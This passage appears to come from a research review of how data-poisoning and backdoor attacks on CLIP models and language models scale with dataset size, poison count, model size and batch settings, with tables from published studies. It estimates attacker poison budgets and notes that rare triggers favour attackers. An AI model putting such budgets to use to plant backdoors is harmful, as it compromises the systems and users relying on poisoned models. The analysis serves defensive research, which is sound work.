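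Dataset size and training length also grew together in these runs, as they do whenever the number of epochs is fixed. More clean data dilutes the poison, but the extra updates give the model more time to learn it. This may be why 150 poisoned pairs had a higher ASR among 1 million pairs than among 100,000 in the RoCLIP tests of 2023.

### A fixed rate in datasets of different sizes

The opposite design keeps the rate constant while the count varies. Yang and colleagues did this in 2024, though their purpose was only to show that SafeCLIP works on several datasets. They poisoned 0.05% of each dataset for the patch and 0.15% for the other triggers. The table gives the ASRs of their undefended models and the poison counts those rates imply.

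| Dataset | Pairs | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3 million | 1,500 pairs: 100% | 4,500 pairs: 100% | 4,500: 96% | 4,500: 58.3% |
| Part of CC3M | 1 million | 500: 100% | 1,500: 99.3% | 1,500: 96.3% | 1,500: 71.0% |
| Visual Genome | 108,000 | 54: 1.3% | 162: 90.3% | 162: 18.6% | 162: 28.6% |
| COCO | 80,000 | 40: 31.0% | 120: 95.3% | 120: 7.6% | 120: 71.6% |

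The paper gives Visual Genome's size as 10,877 images, which would mean only five patched pairs. The dataset has 108,077 images, so the paper's figure is almost certainly missing a zero.

At the same poison rate, attack success ranges from 100% to 1.3% in the patch column and from about 96% to 7.6% in the WaNet column. This is the clearest evidence in the CLIP literature that the rate alone doesn't determine success. An experiment on 80,000 pairs at a realistic poison rate can make an attack look harmless when the same rate would work perfectly on 3 million.

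The number of poisoned pairs doesn't fully explain the results either. The patch did better with 40 pairs in COCO than with 54 in Visual Genome, and the clean-label attack did better with 120 pairs in COCO than with 4,500 in CC3M. The datasets differ in more than size. For Visual Genome, Yang and colleagues joined five descriptions of separate image regions into one caption, which could blur the link between a trigger and a single word. They also chose target classes at random, and some classes may be rare in the smaller datasets. Training length also differed, since 48 epochs take about 15,000 updates on COCO and 280,000 on CC3M.

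The Blended attack's results barely changed between datasets, with an ASR above 90% even at 120 poisoned pairs. Its trigger covers the whole image, so random cropping can't remove it and the model may need fewer examples to learn it. The number of poisoned pairs needed therefore seems to depend on the trigger, and a threshold measured for a patch shouldn't be applied to backdoors in general.

### Dilution that ASR can hide

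Once an attack succeeds nearly every time, ASR can't show whether extra clean data is weakening it. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues planted 1,500 patched pairs in subsets of CC3M and in the full dataset.

| Pairs | Poison rate | No defense | After CleanCLIP | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.3% | 99.73% | 24.66% | 0.03% |
| 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.85% | 10.91% | 0.24% |
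| 3 million | 0.05% | 99.94% | 7.7% | 0% |

Without a defense, the ASR stayed near its maximum, as a count rule predicts. But CleanCLIP removed more of the backdoor when the model had trained on more clean data. The larger dataset seems to have left a weaker backdoor, even though it still worked on almost every image before CleanCLIP.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about λ₂, the weight on CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss. The paper implies in one passage that the experiment used a weight of 8, but says in another that it used 1 and that raising the weight to 8 cut the 24.66% to 14%. The 7.7% for the full dataset matches a result the paper reports elsewhere for a weight of 8. At equal weights, the decline is therefore still substantial, probably from 14% to 7.7% with a weight of 8, or from 24.66% to 10.46% (CleanCLIP's result in the main experiment)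 with a weight of 1.

The poison rate isn't the only possible cause. The model trained on 500,000 pairs had a sixth as many updates and was probably weaker in general. Fine-tuning may affect a weaker model differently even when that model has learned the backdoor equally well. Still, if the pattern holds at larger scales, backdoors in web-scale models could be easier to remove than the experiments on CC3M suggest.

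### Targeted poisoning at 15 million and 400 million

For targeted poisoning, the evidence suggests that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned pairs. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis succeeded 40% of the time with three pairs in CC3M and 20% of the time with 15 pairs in YFCC15M, a poison rate of 0.0001% in both cases. The attack was half as successful on the larger dataset despite using five times as many pairs, though they described that dataset as not much harder to poison. If the datasets were otherwise equivalent, matching the 40% would take more than 15 pairs, which implies an exponent above 1.

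The CC3M and YFCC15M experiments weren't equivalent, because YFCC15M's captions are noisier and both experiments attacked photos from CC3M's validation set, which were less typical of the YFCC model's training data. The difference in success rates could also be partly luck. If each percentage comes from 32 attempts, the difference is about 13 successes against six.

The only poisoned pretraining run at hundreds of millions of pairs described so far is also a targeted attack. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues swapped 1,000 images per target in LAION-400M, and the resulting model gave six of ten attacked images the attacker's label. If success depended only on the number of poisoned pairs, 1,000 should work almost every time, since 50 per image worked on 15 of 16 images against an undefended model trained on a dataset of 1 million. The LAION attack also repeated each target's poison more often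 during training, 32,000 times compared with 1,200.

This comparison suggests that the extra clean data weakened the attack, but the evidence is weak. If both attacks had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 5% of the time. The captions also differed, because the LAION attack could use only those already attached to cheap expired domains.

The results in *ToxicTextCLIP* are less favorable to the rate rule. Its baseline attack used 35 ordinary captions per image in a dataset of 1 million pairs and succeeded on 62.5% of targets, almost the same as on LAION-400M. Going from 35 pairs in 1 million to 1,000 in 400 million would mean that the number of poisoned pairs needed grows as dataset size to the power 0.56, but neither 35 nor 1,000 is necessarily the smallest number that would have worked. In *ToxicTextCLIP*'s tests, success leveled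 off at about 35 captions per image. If attacks with ordinary captions reach a ceiling near 60%, the LAION attack may have reached it too, and a few dozen pairs might have worked just as well there.

The largest datasets used to test backdoors in the studies compared earlier are copies of CC12M, with at most 12.4 million pairs. Larger poisoned runs may exist, especially inside companies that train their own models. Published tests are often much smaller. For example, *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) trained a CLIP model from scratch on 50,000 pairs.

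### Larger models learn the trigger more reliably

Web-scale models usually have larger encoders as well as more training data. Carlini and Terzis varied the size of the model while training on CC3M. The backdoor never worked in models with 1 million parameters and worked in only some models with 5 million. At 30 million parameters it worked in all of them, with z-scores between 5.1 and 5.9.

So model size may offset some of the dilution. If the count needed also falls with the number of parameters M, the power law becomes

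$$
k=k_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^a\left(\frac{M}{M_0}\right)^{-b}
$$

and if M grows in proportion to N^c, the exponent that an attacker actually faces is a − bc. With a at 0.5, b at 0.5 and c at 1, for example, the same number of poisoned pairs would work at every scale, even though extra clean data makes any given model harder to poison.

Nobody has measured b for CLIP, and the trend may not continue. A model with 1 million parameters may be too small to learn much, in which case the experiment shows only that the encoder needs enough capacity. The type of encoder can also matter more than its size. For a patch, Huang and colleagues used a poison rate ten times as high on the ViT-B/16 as on the smaller ResNet-50.

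### What image classifiers and language models add

Research on ordinary image classifiers shows that no single exponent fits every attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) held the poison rate at 1% and increased the size of a CIFAR-10 training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500.

| Attack | 5 poisoned | 50 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
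|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 4% | 30% | 68% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 56% | 59% | 62% | 53% |
| Feature collision (one image) | 46% | 63% | 76% | 72% | 80% | 78% |
| Convex polytope (one image) | 100% | 88% | 76% | 55% | 43% | 26% |

The clean-label backdoor barely works until the attacker has about 300 poisoned images and then improves quickly, which looks like a threshold in the count. The convex polytope attack, which surrounds the attacked image with poisoned ones in the classifier's feature space, succeeds steadily less often even though the number of poisoned images grows 100-fold across the row. If success depended only on the poison rate, both rows would be flat. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that a percentage alone is a poor measure of an attacker's budget.

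The researchers trained a network from scratch only for the clean-label backdoor in this table. For the other three attacks, they fine-tuned a network that was already trained. The trends also disappeared when they repeated the test with a standard fine-tuning setup. The convex polytope attack then succeeded 19% of the time with five images, 33% with 25 and 4% with 500.

Experiments on language models provide stronger evidence for a count rule, at a much larger scale. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the rest, all from the two smaller sizes, on half or double that amount. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training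 data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was about as effective when models were trained on half or double the usual amount of text.

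These results put a rough upper limit on the exponent. The clean data grew about 22-fold, and the number needed was more than 100 and at most 250 at both ends of that range. The steepest possible increase is therefore from 100 to 250, an exponent of ln 2.5 / ln 22, or about 0.3. This is a net exponent, because the models grew along with the data. For CLIP, an exponent of 0.3 would raise the 300 pairs needed at 3 million to about 1,300 at 400 million.

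Fine-tuning experiments show the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in an agent based on Qwen3-4B and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when the training set was so small that 750 examples would have been almost half of it. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, much as it did in Carlini and Terzis's smaller CLIP models.

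The two thresholds, 250 and about 1,000, also show that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs can stay constant across dataset sizes but differ several-fold between attacks.

### What carries over to a contrastive loss

The most plausible reason for a count rule is that clean data rarely contains the trigger, whether a phrase or a patch, so adding more clean data dilutes the poison without contradicting it. This reason applies to both kinds of model.

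This reasoning works less well for targeted poisoning. The target image, such as a chosen photo of a dog, has no trigger and shows something ordinary. A larger dataset contains more photos of similar dogs with truthful captions, and training on them counteracts the poison by pulling that region of the embedding space back toward "dog". This would explain why targeted attacks seem to weaken with scale more than patch backdoors do, though no experiment has tested the explanation.

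Even a patch may face opposition at web scale. Hundreds of millions of web images include chessboards, QR codes and checked borders, and a model may not distinguish all of them from a small checkerboard. Suppose a fraction q of clean pairs contains something the encoder confuses with the trigger, and the attacker needs c poisoned pairs to outweigh each one, in addition to the k₀ pairs needed to teach the trigger at all:

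$$
k(N)=k_0+c\,q\,N
$$

If k₀ is 300, c is 1, and one clean pair in a million contains a lookalike, the attacker needs 303 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million and 700 in one of 400 million, which is close to a count rule. If one clean pair in 10,000 contains a lookalike, the attacker needs 600 and 40,300. In this model the first term dominates in small datasets and the second in large ones, so a count rule can gradually turn into a rate rule as the data grows. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a flat line up to 3 million pairs is weak evidence about 400 million. They also suggest that attackers should prefer rare patterns.

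Language models and CLIP also learn different amounts from each poisoned example. A poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiments contains 400 to 900 random tokens, and the model has to predict each of them. A poisoned pair gives CLIP one false match each time it appears. We have no reason to expect 250 documents to be equivalent to 250 pairs, so the language-model results are better evidence about the exponent than about the count.

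Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) give a further reason not to extend a small-scale trend too far. Their theoretical paper, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studies how much poison damages a model's performance on clean text. In their language models, the damage grew roughly as a power of the poison rate, and the exponent changed with model size and during training. They also analyzed a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, and a higher value of q* means those examples are rarer. If the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of samples, the damage scales as the poison rate to the power q*/(q* + 2). If the samples first become plentiful relative to the dimensions, the exponent is 2 − 2/q*.

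For q* = 3, these powers are 0.6 and 1.33. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth would reduce the damage by a factor of 4 in one regime and 22 in the other, so an exponent fitted in one regime would give badly wrong predictions in the other.

These exponents can't replace a in the formula for the poison count. Halder and colleagues measured general damage to the model, whereas a successful backdoor leaves clean performance almost unchanged. Their solvable model also has no contrastive loss and no trigger. As in their results, though, the exponent for backdoors may depend on the ratio of data to model size.

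### Batches and exposures at 400 million pairs

Training settings also change with scale. OpenAI trained CLIP for 32 epochs in batches of 32,768, while Carlini and Terzis used up to 30 epochs and batches of 1,024. The table compares their CC3M experiment with three hypothetical attacks on a dataset of 400 million pairs, one for each exponent.

| | CC3M | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
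| Poison count | 300 | 300 | 3,460 | 40,000 |
| Exposures | 9,000 | 9,600 | 111,000 | 1.28 million |
| Training updates | 88,000 | 391,000 | 391,000 | 391,000 |
| Poisoned pairs per batch | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.28 | 3.3 |
| Batches with any poison | 10% | 2.4% | 25% | 96% |

The web-scale dataset is 133 times as large as the small one, but the model gets only about 4.4 times as many updates because the batches are larger. With the same 300 poisoned pairs, the number of updates that include poison stays at roughly 9,000. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn an attack, because in their tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. If the same is true of CLIP, the 300 pairs lose less of their effect at web scale than their low poison rate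 suggests.

In those tests, however, poison made up 10 to 50% of a poisoned batch. Even the 3.3 pairs in the last column make up only 0.01% of a batch, so that kind of crowding is unlikely to matter.

Large batches could also weaken the attack because the loss is averaged over the batch, so a single pair contributes 1/32,768 of it instead of 1/1,024. With plain gradient descent and an unchanged learning rate, 9,600 exposures in the larger batches would move the model only about a thirtieth as far as 9,000 exposures in the smaller ones. In practice the difference should be smaller, because optimizers such as AdamW rescale each update and training with large batches often uses a higher learning rate.

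The other effect is specific to contrastive training. At CC3M's frequency of about one banana caption in 2,200, a batch of 1,024 has 0.5 clean banana captions on average, and a batch of 32,768 has 15. The loss treats each of these as a mismatch for the patched dog, so in the larger batch it pulls the dog's image toward its own banana caption while pushing it away from 15 others on average. Real banana photos are also pushed away from other banana captions, and CLIP still learns to recognize them, so this probably slows the attack without stopping it.

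Comparing small and large batches on the same poisoned dataset would measure these effects with a fraction of the compute needed for a web-scale run. The CC3M results don't isolate them because the studies with different batch sizes also differed in optimizer, captions or number of epochs.

The number of epochs may change too. A model that saw each pair only once would have 300 exposures to 300 poisoned pairs, not 9,600. An attack might still succeed with so few exposures. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, the targeted attack reached an ASR of 50% by the second epoch, when the model had seen each target's 35 poisoned pairs at most twice. But that dataset had 1 million pairs, and the same 70 exposures would be spread much more thinly among 400 million.

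### A stronger model resists and remembers

Models trained on CC3M are poor classifiers, with less than a third of the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's released CLIP. A trigger can change a weak model's prediction more easily. If the model barely recognizes the dog in a patched photo, a small push toward "banana" can be enough, but the patch needs a much larger effect if the model strongly favors "dog".

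A better model may also be better at learning rare patterns, as the experiments on model size suggest. It is not known which effect is stronger at web scale. Bansal and colleagues put a backdoor into OpenAI's model, which shows that an accurate encoder can contain one, but they did it by fine-tuning the model, not by poisoning web-scale pretraining.
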